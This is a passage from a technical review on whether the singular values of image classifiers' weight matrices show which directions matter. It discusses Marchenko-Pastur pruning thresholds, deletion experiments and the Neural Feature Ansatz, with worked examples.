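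The method takes pairs of images and calculates how a small change to each weight would move the classifier's output for one image towards or away from its output for the other. It decomposes these results, rather than the weights themselves, by looking for a limited set of combined weight changes, called subnetworks, such that a few of them can approximately reproduce the result for any pair. The data therefore determine both what the method decomposes and which parts it finds.

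The researchers applied this to one block of convolutional layers in MobileNetV3, using 100 subnetworks, and looked at the images that each subnetwork affected most. Some subnetworks seemed to respond to certain animal faces, colours, backgrounds or objects. The reconstruction error was 23%, and 40% of the subnetworks were never used. On toy networks, the researchers had checked that changing one subnetwork mainly affected the relevant inputs, but for MobileNetV3 they relied mostly on inspecting the images. Many of its subnetworks were harder to interpret than those from a small language model, even though the language model's reconstruction error was higher, at 40%.

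## Does removing the strong directions change what the classifier does?

An experiment can help show whether the directions with the largest singular values are the most important to a particular classifier. The analyst deletes directions from a weight matrix, usually starting with those that have the smallest singular values, and runs the classifier on test images after each deletion. If the largest are the most important, accuracy should hold until only a few directions are left.

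Several groups have run this experiment on image classifiers. Most wanted smaller or more accurate networks, so they measured accuracy and rarely asked what a direction represents.

### What random weights look like

Every matrix has a largest singular value, even one filled with random numbers, so an analyst needs a baseline before calling a direction strong. The usual baseline is the Marchenko-Pastur law, published in 1967, which gives the singular values to expect from a large random matrix. Suppose the matrix has n rows and m columns, with m no larger than n, and its entries are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Nearly all its singular values then lie in the range

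s√n × (1 − √(m/n)) to s√n × (1 + √(m/n))

For example, a matrix with 1,024 rows, 256 columns and random entries with a standard deviation of 1/32 has singular values between 0.5 and 1.5, a range researchers call the bulk. Its top direction stretches an input three times as much as its bottom direction, although neither direction means anything.

A network's weights usually start as random numbers of this kind, so their singular values fit the law before training. Researchers often model the trained matrix as W = S + R, where S holds a few learned patterns and R is leftover noise. A singular value well above the bulk is too large to come from R alone, so they treat it as learned structure. They attribute the values inside the bulk mainly to R and predict that deleting them will reduce accuracy only slightly.

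One reason for this prediction is that R makes only small, unrelated changes to the outputs. If R has 1,000 rows and entries with a standard deviation of 1/√1000, it changes each output by about 0.03 for an input of length one. Such changes should barely affect a later layer that responds to a particular pattern. This reasoning depends on R being independent of the activations and on later layers not amplifying many small changes at once.

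Even if the model is right, the edge of the bulk does not separate signal from noise cleanly. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi, 2025) uses a theorem by Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi to measure how noise distorts learned patterns. For a large square matrix whose noise bulk ends at 2, a learned pattern of strength θ > 1 produces a singular value of θ + 1/θ, and the squared cosine similarity between the singular vector and the true pattern is 1 − 1/θ².

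A pattern of strength 3 therefore produces a singular value of 3.33, with a squared similarity of 0.89. At strength 1.1, the singular value is 2.01, just outside the bulk, and the squared similarity is only 0.17, so a picture of that singular vector would be mostly noise. A pattern of strength 0.9 produces no separate singular value, so the network can have learned a pattern that doesn't appear outside the bulk.

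### Deleting the weakest directions first

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022) ran an early test on image classifiers in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. In some runs they shuffled a fraction of the labels, so the network had to memorise wrong labels as well as learn the real classes.

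In the first hidden layer of a fully connected network, the Marchenko-Pastur fit put the edge of the bulk at a singular value of about 2. A second method tested whether the entries of each singular vector looked like independent draws from a bell curve. Vectors began to fail this test at singular values above 2.3, a range that contained 14.3% of the singular values. The two methods agree well, and neither uses any images.

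The researchers then set singular values to zero, starting with the smallest. In a convolutional layer of a network trained on correct labels, training accuracy held until they had removed about 90% of the singular values. Test accuracy also depended only on the largest ones. They found the same in AlexNet and VGG-19, two classifiers trained on ImageNet, when they removed singular values from one layer near the output. They did not retrain these networks afterward, so this is good evidence that the largest singular values in those layers were enough for most test images.

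The networks with shuffled labels complicate this result. When every label was random, training accuracy dropped sharply once the researchers removed more than 30% of the singular values from the same convolutional layer. They concluded that the network stores memorised labels in the middle of its spectrum, in singular vectors that look random. This is plausible because random labels have no pattern for the weights to reflect. A direction can therefore look random in a test and still hold something the network learned. A classifier that had memorised a few odd photographs might store them in the same way.

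Staats and colleagues found that, in networks trained with 40% of the labels shuffled, removing about 90% of the singular values in the hidden layers raised test accuracy by up to 2.5%. The gain reached about 6% when they also shrank the large singular values to correct for the inflation that noise causes. They used 2,000 labelled validation images to decide how much to remove from each layer, so the method did not rely on the weights alone.

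The gains disappeared in networks that the researchers deliberately overtrained. Accuracy fell earlier as they removed singular values and never rose above its starting point. They interpret this as information and noise mixing in the spectrum until no clear boundary remains between them. For VGG-19, the filter raised accuracy by 0.3% on the validation images but did not raise it on a separate test set.

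### The threshold as a pruning rule

If the bulk is noise, an engineer could find its edge and delete every singular value below it without looking at any data. Berlyand, Sandier and colleagues applied this idea during training on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST in *Enhancing Accuracy in Deep Learning Using Random Matrix Theory* (2023). Every few passes through the training images, they fitted the law to each layer and removed a growing share of the singular values below the edge. Their pruned networks reached about 98.5% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 70% to 85% for the same designs without pruning. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy was about 89% with pruning and 65% to 70% without.

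These gaps are mostly evidence about training. The unpruned networks did unusually badly compared with the small bilinear classifiers described earlier, which reach about 98% on MNIST. The pruned networks also kept training after each deletion, so they could repair any damage. Accuracy just before and just after each deletion is more relevant, and it changed little in one Fashion-MNIST network. Even so, Berlyand and colleagues kept some small singular values, because removing all of them could leave the network unable to fit the data.

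Nishikawa and colleagues evaluated the threshold by comparing two ways of estimating the edge on a fully connected network, LeNet (an early convolutional network) and AlexNet, each trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They scored each resulting threshold by how closely the theorem predicts the kept singular vectors match the true patterns, then checked this score against test accuracy.

The two estimates usually gave similar cuts. On MNIST, they kept 20 and 17 of the 512 directions in the second layer of the fully connected network. In AlexNet's first two fully connected layers, they kept 10 or 11, about one for each class. The correlation between the score and test accuracy was between 0.85 and 0.93, but part of that may be because both can rise as a network keeps more directions. The comparison also shows only that a better-placed cut lowers accuracy less, and some cuts lower it considerably.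 In one MNIST network, deleting the singular values inside the bulk lowered accuracy from 98.3% to 94.2%, more than tripling the number of errors.

Nishikawa and colleagues chose these three designs because an earlier study had rejected the hypothesis that the designs' singular values have a heavy tail. Larger networks often seem to have one, which leaves no obvious edge at which to set the threshold. The threshold is therefore better justified in small classifiers than in the networks people use in practice.

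### Vision transformers

Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues (2025) report the clearest failure of the threshold in an image classifier, though they had expected it to work. In *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via a Combination of the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution*, they pruned vision transformers trained on ImageNet. By their measure, an average of about 89% of the singular values in each layer of the base model fell below the threshold. But they report, without giving figures, that removing small singular values "significantly degraded the network's performance". They dropped this step and instead deleted small individual weights and small entries within the singular vectors, using the Marchenko-Pastur law mainly to decide how heavily to prune each layer.

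A follow-up, *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution* (Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues, 2026), gives figures for several ways of pruning the same vision transformer, which is 85.11% accurate before pruning. One method deletes the smallest weights. Another targets the part of each matrix below the Marchenko-Pastur edge. A third deletes too many weights, then restores those that seem most useful.

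| ImageNet accuracy (%) after pruning | 30% of weights removed | 50% removed | 70% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest weights | 84.46 | 81.67 | 67.44 |
| Below the edge | 84.55 | 82.57 | 71.53 |
| Delete, then restore | 84.55 | 83.27 | 77.94 |

The spectrum contains some useful information, since pruning below the edge beats pruning by weight size at all three levels. But restoring weights improves the results, which suggests that the part below the edge also contains things the network needs. Berlyand and colleagues call removing that part outright "too coarse" for modern vision transformers and do not claim that every direction in it is noise. All the networks in the table were briefly retrained after pruning, so the figures measure how well a pruned network can recover, not which directions the original network was using.

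The law also fits some layers far better than others. In one matrix of this transformer, 99.73% of the singular values lie in the bulk and the fit is almost perfect, while in another 73% do and the fit is poor. An analyst who applied the same rule to both would rely on a model of the weights that clearly fails for the second matrix.

The paper's mathematical guarantee depends on the activations each training image produces, not on singular values alone. For each image, it multiplies the removed part of the matrix by those activations and uses the result to calculate a limit on how far any class score can move. The predicted label can change only if the gap between the top two scores is at most twice that limit. For example, if the top scores are 7.0 and 5.5 and deletion moves each score by no more than 0.7, the gap shrinks by at most 1.4 and the label stays the same.

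The Marchenko-Pastur edge can replace this calculation only if the removed part is random and independent of the images. Even then, the limit depends on the size of the activations and on how strongly later layers amplify a change. The researchers have not worked out that amplification for modern transformer blocks, so they use the guarantee to guide their method but have not proved that it holds for the networks in the table.

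### Ranking pixels instead of directions

Another group trains the network so that its spectrum ranks the input pixels directly. Chicchi, Buffoni and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Input Feature Relevance via Spectral Neural Networks*, call their method spectral parametrisation. They treat the pixels and the neurons of the next layer as points in a single network, and write all the connections between them as one large square matrix. Training adjusts this matrix's eigenvalues and eigenvectors instead of adjusting the weights directly. In the version they use, the weight from pixel i to neuron j is

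wⱼᵢ = λᵢ × ψⱼᵢ

The eigenvalue λᵢ scales every connection leaving pixel i, and ψⱼᵢ is an entry of an eigenvector. During training, a penalty on large eigenvalues pushes λᵢ towards zero for pixels the network does not need. The researchers then rank the pixels by the size of λᵢ, adjusted for the length of the eigenvector.

This amounts roughly to ranking each pixel by the combined size of the weights that leave it, which differs from a singular value decomposition. In the two-pixel layer with rows (1, 3) and (3, 1), both columns have the same length, so the pixels tie. The singular values, 4 and 2, show that the layer stretches overall brightness more than contrast. An analyst can use the pixel ranking to find which pixels a classifier relies on, but not which patterns it detects in them.

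The researchers first tested the ranking on artificial data. One dataset had 20 inputs, only some of which differed between the two classes. The irrelevant inputs received eigenvalues of about zero, and the others received larger eigenvalues the more they differed between the classes. In a harder dataset, no single input revealed the class, but certain pairs matched in one class and often had opposite signs in the other. Both inputs in a pair received the same eigenvalue, which was larger for more informative pairs. These results are strong because the researchers knew in advance which inputs mattered.

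One test added pixels from real images to the classifier's input in order of rank. In a network that separates 0s from 1s, the top 20 of 784 pixels gave nearly the same accuracy as the whole image, while sets of 20 random pixels did much worse. In a network that separates 5s from 9s, 14 pixels gave about 90% accuracy. Most of these were at the upper right, where a 9 has a closed loop and a 5 does not.

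Random pixels are a fairly easy control to beat, because many MNIST pixels are dark in almost every picture. A harder control would be the 20 pixels that vary most across the images, or those whose average brightness differs most between the two digits. If those sets worked equally well, the analyst would learn little from the eigenvalues beyond what the images already show.

The ranking also depends on the training. Chicchi and colleagues used 5,000 passes through the MNIST training images, with the penalty in place, to concentrate the ranking on a few pixels. With much less training, the important pixels spread across nearly the whole picture, though the network still classified the images accurately. The short list of pixels is therefore partly a result of training the network to use few of them, and an ordinary classifier for the same digits may well use many more.

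### Small singular values that matter

*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024), from the group that reported the boundary between noise and information, gives the most detailed evidence against ranking by size. It covers the language models BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B. The researchers sorted the singular values of each matrix into ten equal groups, or deciles. In Pythia, they deleted one decile at a time from every matrix of a given type and measured the rise in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well.

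Removing the top decile of singular values always did a lot of damage. In the feed-forward matrices, however, removing the bottom decile did more damage than removing some of the middle deciles. This is hard to explain by how much of the matrix was removed, because the smallest singular values account for the least of it.

The Marchenko-Pastur law has a lower edge as well as an upper one, which helps to explain the result. In the 1,024-by-256 example, random singular values lie between 0.5 and 1.5, so a value of 0.1 departs from the law just as a value of 3 does, and training must have shrunk it. The feed-forward matrices had outliers at both ends of the spectrum, so an analyst who looked only for large values would have missed half of them.

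To see whether these outliers were related to the data, the researchers computed the covariance matrix of the activations entering each layer. They compared each singular vector with the eigenvectors of that matrix and recorded the best match. In one BERT matrix, the singular vectors of outliers at both ends had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with their best match, while chance would give roughly 0.1 in 768 dimensions. The similarity was much lower inside the bulk. In matrices whose singular values all fitted the law, there was almost no overlap.

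This supports using the law to find learned structure, as long as the analyst uses both edges. It does not show that the data vary widely along each of these directions, because the best match could be an eigenvector with a small eigenvalue. If the data do vary widely along them, the variance formula given earlier explains how a small singular value can matter.

Fine-tuning, which means further training on a narrower task, made the small singular values more important. When Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions, removing the smallest decile of values beforehand had little effect on the final accuracy, but removing it afterwards caused a sharp drop. The published version of *Small Singular Values Matter* reports that the smallest decile can be the third most influential of the ten after fine-tuning. Staats and colleagues infer that fine-tuning works largely through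 the directions with the smallest values. The contrast may also arise because only a model pruned before fine-tuning can learn to do without the missing directions.

These experiments used language models, and there is no equally detailed test on images. The closest is in an appendix to the same study, which again uses CIFAR-10. The researchers trained one fully connected network normally and another in a way that kept its weights close to their random starting values. The first reached 53% accuracy and the second 44%. Deleting the smallest 20% of singular values from three layers hardly affected the first network but clearly damaged the second.

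A second experiment on CIFAR-10 is more informative. The researchers froze the first two layers of a network at their random starting values and trained only the later layers, reaching 46% accuracy. They then deleted singular values from the first two layers until 80% of their total was gone, and accuracy fell to chance. The same procedure lowered a fully trained network's accuracy only from 53.5% to 50%.

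The frozen layers contained no learned weights, so their singular values should fit the Marchenko-Pastur law. The classifier still needed these layers because its later layers had learned to use the particular random mixture of pixels they produced. In this image classifier, then, looking random did not make a direction safe to remove. The experiment does not test whether unusually small singular values matter in vision models as they do in Pythia. The damage to vision transformers suggests they might, but Berlyand and colleagues did not report which of the small values caused it.

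### What a deletion can prove

If a bilinear classifier keeps its accuracy after truncation, we can conclude only that the remaining directions are sufficient for that accuracy on the images tested. The original network may still have used the deleted directions, and it may not have used each remaining direction in the way the analyst describes.

Suppose two directions each add 5 to the "trousers" score for a picture of trousers, and the next-highest class scores 4. Deleting either direction leaves a score of 5, so the label stays the same. Testing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters, but deleting both leaves a score of 0, and the classifier gets the picture wrong. An analyst who kept only the first direction could correctly report that it was sufficient for the label, even though the original network used both on every such picture.

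A large drop in accuracy can also mislead. The two-pixel bilinear layer described earlier gave scores of 400, 396 and 396 to three pictures of equal total brightness. Its brightness direction contributed the same 400 to each score. Suppose a rival class always scores 398, so the first picture goes to our class and the other two go to the rival. If we delete the brightness direction, the scores fall to 0, −4 and −4, and all three pictures go to the rival.

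Deleting the brightness direction damages the classifier only because it removes a constant contribution that the classifier needs. Replacing the direction's contribution with its average over the images, 400, would leave every label unchanged. Setting it to zero produces scores that the rest of the classifier never receives in normal use. Deleting many directions at once in a deep network may likewise push activations outside the range that later layers learned to handle. Some of the damage then comes from the unfamiliar activations rather than from lost information. Replacing each contribution with its average reduces this problem, but it requires images and can still create unusual combinations.

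Other parts of a network may also compensate for a deletion. A normalisation step, which rescales activations to a standard size, can amplify whatever is left. Retraining allows far more compensation because the network can move the lost information elsewhere. Accuracy after retraining is therefore weaker evidence of what the network was using than accuracy in the experiments where Staats, Thamm and Rosenow deleted singular values and tested the network immediately.

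Controls such as deleting random directions of the same total size would make these experiments more informative. Removing two directions with singular values of 3 and 4 takes 25 from the sum of squared singular values, while removing ten with values of 0.5 each takes 2.5. If the first deletion does more harm, that may be just because it changes the matrix more. Matching the number of directions, as in the background-deletion experiment on CLIP, does not rule this out.

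The most direct control for this dispute would use data to rank the directions. The analyst would multiply each squared singular value by the variance of real activations along its direction, keep the same number of directions as before, and compare the classifier's accuracy under the two rankings. If both rankings did equally well, the size of the singular values would be an adequate substitute for measuring the data in that classifier. If the data-based ranking did much better, ranking by the weights alone would have put the wrong directions first. The image experiments described here do not report this comparison.

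Finally, researchers should report the effect on each class. MNIST has about 1,000 test images of each digit, so a deletion that makes the classifier misread 100 of the 5s lowers overall accuracy by only one percentage point. ImageNet has 1,000 classes with equal numbers of validation images, so misclassifying every image in one class would lower a network's overall accuracy by at most 0.1 points. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's ablation on Casper's challenge was convincing partly because they measured accuracy separately on pictures resembling the hint image and pictures resembling its negative.

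## Does the output respond to the directions the weights single out?

Deleting a direction is a drastic change that can damage a classifier for reasons that have little to do with normal use. A gentler test is to move the input slightly along a direction and measure how much the class scores change. The AGOP summarises the results for every direction in one matrix, which researchers can compare with a second matrix calculated from a layer's weights alone.

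### Two matrices for one layer

Suppose the input to a layer moves a small distance along z, a direction of length one. For each unit of movement, the layer's own output changes by Wz. The squared length of that change is

|Wz|² = zᵀ(WᵀW)z

The matrix in brackets is the weight Gram matrix.

The network's final output, f, changes by ∇f·z, where ∇f is the gradient of f with respect to the layer's input. This slope differs from image to image, so we square it and take the average:

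average of (∇f·z)² = zᵀ(average of ∇f∇fᵀ)z

The matrix in brackets is now the AGOP. Its eigenvectors are at right angles to each other, so the right-hand side is a weighted average of its eigenvalues, with weights that depend on how closely z lines up with each eigenvector. This average can't exceed the largest eigenvalue, and it reaches that value when z is the top eigenvector, so the top eigenvector is the direction of greatest average sensitivity. For a classifier with several class scores, researchers calculate one matrix for each score and add the matrices.

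The Neural Feature Ansatz (NFA) predicts that the first matrix is proportional to some power of the second. Researchers test this by treating each matrix as a long list of numbers and comparing the lists. Some use cosine similarity, and others use Pearson correlation, which first subtracts each list's average.

Neither measure directly tests whether the two matrices rank directions in the same order. The two-pixel layer from earlier has a Gram matrix with rows (10, 6) and (6, 10), which puts overall brightness first. If the class score is 2y − 2x, the AGOP has rows (4, −4) and (−4, 4), and brightness has no effect. The cosine similarity, which can't be negative for matrices of this kind, is still 0.24. The Pearson correlation is 1, because subtracting the averages removes the disagreement about brightness. A perfect correlation here depends on the matrices being tiny, but high scores can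 also hide disagreements between larger matrices. If one matrix has eigenvalues of 10, 1 and 0 along three directions and the other has 10, 0 and 1, their cosine similarity is 0.99 because they agree on the top direction, even though they completely disagree about the second.

### The match in trained image classifiers

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) proposed the NFA in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* and tested it on fully connected ReLU networks. Most of their tests used tables of data, but some used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. In networks trained to detect stubble, neckties, smiles or rosy cheeks, the two matrices had a correlation of at least 0.97 in the first layer, and their top eigenvectors looked the same when drawn as pictures.

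In *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) extended the test to AlexNet and the VGG and ResNet families, all trained on ImageNet. For each convolutional layer, they averaged the gradients over patches as well as images.

| Network and data | Layers | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 121 tabular tasks | All | Median above 0.85 |
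| Fully connected, four CelebA tasks | First | 0.970 to 0.998 |
| Fully connected, rosy cheeks | Second to fifth | Above 0.78 |
| AlexNet and VGG13, ImageNet | Every convolutional layer | Above 0.9 |

The ImageNet result is the best evidence that the NFA applies to conventional image classifiers, since nobody designed these networks to satisfy it. The correlation was also above 0.9 in most of the other layers tested. When Beaglehole and colleagues visualised the effect of the two matrices on a photograph in the early layers of VGG11 and AlexNet, both emphasised edges.

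Radhakrishnan and colleagues also used the matrices to find what a classifier relied on. They trained a network to detect lipstick with 90.8% accuracy and found that the diagonals of both matrices were largest at the eyes. Giving every test face the same person's lips lowered accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.2 points. The matrices had successfully identified a feature that few people would have guessed a lipstick detector uses. But the experiment supports the explanation read from the weights only indirectly, because the researchers used the AGOP to decide which pixels around the eyes to replace, and a diagonal ranks individual pixels rather than directions.

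These studies differ in how they checked the match against untrained networks. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that the trained Gram matrix was less correlated with the Gram matrix at the start of training than with the AGOP. This shows that the weights changed, but not whether the Gram matrix already matched the AGOP before training. Beaglehole and colleagues made the more useful comparison for ResNets and found that the two matrices were less correlated in networks with random weights than in trained ones.

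In their tests on tabular data, Radhakrishnan and colleagues subtracted each layer's starting weights before calculating the Gram matrix. An analyst who downloads a classifier usually doesn't have those starting weights, so the decomposition includes whatever remains of them in the trained weights.

### How much agreement is built in

Some of the agreement would exist without any training. Let h = Wx be a layer's output. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the input x is Wᵀ times the gradient with respect to h. Putting this into the definition of the AGOP gives

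AGOP = WᵀKW

where K is the average outer product of the gradients with respect to h. K depends on the later layers and, in most networks, on the images. If K is the identity matrix, the AGOP and the weight Gram matrix are equal.

For a singular vector vᵢ with singular value σᵢ and output direction uᵢ, this means that

sensitivity along vᵢ = σᵢ² × uᵢᵀKuᵢ

The weights supply the first factor, and the second measures how strongly the rest of the network responds to the direction uᵢ. In the two-pixel example with score 2y − 2x, the second factor is 0 for brightness and 2 for contrast. The earlier formula for output variance also had a factor missing from the weights, the spread of the data.

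Because σᵢ² appears in both the Gram matrix and the AGOP, the two tend to agree somewhat even if K is unrelated to W. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, measured this effect by replacing K with a random matrix that had the same eigenvalues. For a network trained on artificial data with 32 inputs, of which only five mattered, the cosine similarity between the Gram matrix and the AGOP was 0.93 with the real K and 0.53 with the random one. For a network trained to detect glasses in CelebA photographs, they compared the diagonals of the two matrices, and the Pearson correlation fell from 0.91 with the real K to 0.04 with the random one.

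This strong control shows that the trained weights and the later layers had become aligned in ways the eigenvalues alone don't explain. The difference between 0.53 and 0.04 may partly reflect the choice of measure, since only Pearson correlation subtracts the average.

Built-in agreement also limits what we can learn from a theorem by Beaglehole and colleagues. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the later layers, the NFA holds exactly for a convolutional layer after one step of training from zero weights. After that step, every row of W is a multiple of the same vector, s. The Gram matrix is then a multiple of ssᵀ, and so is WᵀKW for any K that doesn't make it zero. The two matrices match because the layer has only one direction, with no others to rank it against.

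The similarity can be very high before training, so the value after training can overstate the effect of training when reported alone. In *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, Tansley, Massart and Cartis trained a network with five linear layers followed by a ReLU layer on artificial data, and calculated the AGOP for the linear part. The cosine similarity between the first layer's Gram matrix and the fifth root of the AGOP was 0.915 before training and 1.000 afterwards.

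The fifth root, which comes from a theorem discussed below, probably accounts for much of the high starting value. The Gram matrix of a random layer with more outputs than inputs already resembles the identity, and taking a root increases the resemblance by bringing the eigenvalues closer together. For example, a matrix with eigenvalues 32 and 1 has a cosine similarity of 0.73 with the identity, while its fifth root, with eigenvalues 2 and 1, has a similarity of 0.95.

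Training doesn't always improve on the starting value. Tansley and colleagues list one network with five linear layers and very little weight decay that finished at 0.83. It probably also started near 0.915, in which case training made the two matrices less similar.

### How training brings the matrices together

When a network with one output learns from an example, gradient descent adds a multiple of gxᵀ to the layer's weights, where x is the layer's input and g is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the layer's output. Each update therefore changes the layer's output along g, a direction to which the later layers respond. K is the average of ggᵀ, so as updates accumulate, the layer's strong output directions tend to line up with the directions along which K is large.

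Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala found that this alignment develops early. They measured it by subtracting the starting weights from W and recalculating both matrices. In fully connected networks trained on six image collections, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, the correlation was consistently higher with the starting weights removed. They found the same in VGG-11, especially in its deeper layers. In most experiments, the correlations with and without the starting weights converged late in training, as the learned part of the weights outgrew the random part. The finished weights are therefore a better guide to sensitivity when training has moved them far from their starting values.

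They also prove that the match becomes perfect at the very start of training in an idealised case, where the network is infinitely wide and the data are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. Images are not spread this way. The researchers show that the distribution matters by building an artificial dataset for which the first changes to the two matrices are almost unrelated. Gradient descent therefore encourages the match but does not guarantee it for every dataset.

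### Exact agreement in linear networks

Tansley and colleagues prove that the NFA holds exactly for networks made only of linear layers if the layers start out balanced and are trained by gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. Layers are balanced when W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂ for the first two and likewise for every later pair of adjacent layers, and gradient flow keeps them balanced if they start that way.

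With two layers, the proof takes one line:

AGOP = W₁ᵀ(W₂ᵀW₂)W₁ = W₁ᵀ(W₁W₁ᵀ)W₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)²

Each extra layer adds one more power, so for L layers

W₁ᵀW₁ = AGOP^(1/L)

The two matrices rank directions in the same order but assign them very different sizes. In a five-layer network, a direction with half the singular value of another has an average squared slope 1,024 times smaller. Judging importance by singular values would therefore greatly overrate the weaker directions.

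The weights don't need to be balanced at the start if training includes weight decay, which shrinks the imbalance exponentially over time. In experiments with ordinary training methods, the match was usually close when weight decay was strong enough, though deeper networks took longer to reach it. The researchers report similar results for MNIST classifiers.

The theorem is of limited help in analyzing image classifiers. A stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single matrix, so its gradient is the same at every image. The AGOP therefore doesn't depend on the data, and the theorem doesn't address that dependence, which is the hardest part of the problem to solve from weights alone. If the network has only one output, balance also forces every layer to have just one direction, so there are no directions to rank.

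Tansley and colleagues trained nonlinear (ReLU) networks with two to five layers on an artificial function that varied along only five of its 20 input directions. The first layer's singular values reflected this structure at every depth, and more clearly with 8,192 training examples than with 2,048. This is some encouraging evidence that the weights can indicate how many directions matter even in networks that the theorem doesn't cover.

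### A ReLU network whose weights rank nothing

The same paper gives a simple case in which the NFA fails. The function to learn is

f(x, y) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y)

A network with two hidden neurons can compute the function exactly by giving each neuron one input. Its first weight matrix is the identity, so its Gram matrix is too. Every direction then has the same eigenvalue, so the weights don't rank any direction above another.

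Suppose the data fall equally often in each of the four quadrants. The slope with respect to x is 1 when x is greater than 0, and otherwise 0. (The paper mistakenly prints this condition as "greater than 1".) The same applies to y. The gradient is therefore (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, 0), each for a quarter of the inputs. Averaging the outer product of each gradient with itself gives an AGOP equal to one quarter of the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2).

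The AGOP has eigenvalues 0.75 along (0.71, 0.71) and 0.25 along (0.71, −0.71), so moving both inputs up together has three times the average squared effect of moving them in opposite directions. No power of this matrix is proportional to the identity, so the NFA fails even though the network computes the function perfectly. The cosine similarity between the identity and the AGOP is still 0.89, or 0.97 with the square root of the AGOP, so the score can be high even when the weights contain no ranking of directions.

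If y were positive in only 1% of the data and x were always positive, the network would be about 100 times as sensitive along x as along y, even though its weights would be the same. An analyst may face a similar problem when testing a finished classifier on a different kind of image than it was trained on.

Tansley and colleagues show that adding a neuron with no effect on the output can restore the match between the Gram matrix and the AGOP. They add a third neuron with input weights (1, 1) and an output weight of 0. The Gram matrix now has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), exactly proportional to the AGOP. Weight decay would shrink such a neuron towards zero, since it does not help reduce the loss, but the example shows that the two matrices can agree for reasons unrelated to how the network computes its answer.

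The rescaling problem described earlier also rules out any exact relation between the Gram matrix and the AGOP that holds for every ReLU network. Rescaling the first neuron by a factor of ten leaves the AGOP with respect to the network's inputs unchanged, but the Gram matrix's eigenvalues become 100 and 1, so it ranks x far above y. Any link between the two matrices has to come from which of the equivalent networks training produces.

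*A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Nyström, 2026) studies a weaker condition, which is whether the two matrices share a set of eigenvectors, whatever their eigenvalues. If they do, the weights give the right directions but possibly in the wrong order. The ReLU example meets this condition trivially, because any eigenvectors of the AGOP are also eigenvectors of the identity.

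Nyström finds that training doesn't always produce even this weaker match. A layer can also match closely on its input side despite a mismatch on its output side, because multiplying by W shrinks whatever lies along directions with small singular values. In deeper networks, two sources of mismatch partly cancelled each other out. The experiments used artificial data and two regression benchmarks, so it is unclear how far the findings apply to image classifiers.

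### What the weights record when training ends

In *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues derive a relation from the fact that training has converged, rather than conjecturing one and testing it. Their theorem applies to any layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, provided training includes weight decay.

For training example i, let hᵢ be the layer's input and gᵢ the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. With n examples and weight decay of strength λ, training can stop only when the two forces on the weights cancel:

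λW + (1/n) Σ gᵢhᵢᵀ = 0

Multiplying on the left by Wᵀ turns the first term into λWᵀW. By the chain rule, Wᵀgᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's input, which we can call dᵢ. Rearranging gives the theorem:

WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σ dᵢhᵢᵀ

The weight Gram matrix is a sum, over the training examples, of each example's input multiplied by a gradient of the loss. *The Reference Matters* (2026) derives the related result that a combination of the layer's inputs and the loss gradients at those inputs closely approximates the change in the Gram matrix at each training step.

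Suppose a linear classifier with two pixels is trained to give every image a score of 1. In 99 of 100 training images only the first pixel is bright, and in the remaining image only the second is. The loss is half the squared error, and the weight decay coefficient λ is 0.01. Training ends with weights of 0.99 and 0.5. The second pixel is bright 99 times less often than the first, but its weight is about half as large. Without weight decay, both weights would be 1.

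The theorem accounts for the second weight being 0.5. The error on the rare image is −0.5, so the loss gradient with respect to the second pixel is −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25. Since nλ is 1, the theorem gives 0.25 for the square of the second weight. But an analyst who saw only the weight could not infer the data from it, because the weight depends on both how often the pixel was bright and the target scores of those images. A pixel that was bright in 99 images, each with a target score of 0.5 instead of 1, would have almost the same weight.

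This supports the argument that weights carry information about the training data, but it doesn't show that the largest singular values measure sensitivity. The theorem covers only the training examples, and it uses gradients of the loss, whereas the AGOP uses gradients of the output.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues tested the theorem on fully connected ReLU networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with five runs for each. At the end of training, the theorem's matrix generally matched the weight Gram matrix better than the AGOP did. Because the theorem is proved, this result mainly shows that ordinary training gets close enough to a stopping point for the theorem to apply. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the theorem's matrix and the Gram matrix was low for most of training and then rose sharply to nearly perfect, so the theorem's matrix is a poor guide to a classifier whose training stopped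 early.

The researchers also suggest why the NFA so often holds. They study kernel machines, which make predictions by comparing a new input with the training examples. For one family of these machines, the AGOP and a version of the theorem's matrix are both sums over pairs of training examples, and differ only in how much each pair counts. On an arithmetic task, the two weightings were almost proportional. This explanation is plausible, but neither the machines nor the task involved image classification.

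### When the weights and the sensitivities disagree

Boix-Adsera and colleagues also constructed a case in which the NFA almost completely fails. The function to learn has four inputs:

f(x) = 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄

Nearly every example is (1, 1, 0, 0). About one in 100,000 is a random combination of 0s, 1s and 2s. The network's single hidden layer squares each neuron's value, so it is a bilinear layer with two identical weight matrices.

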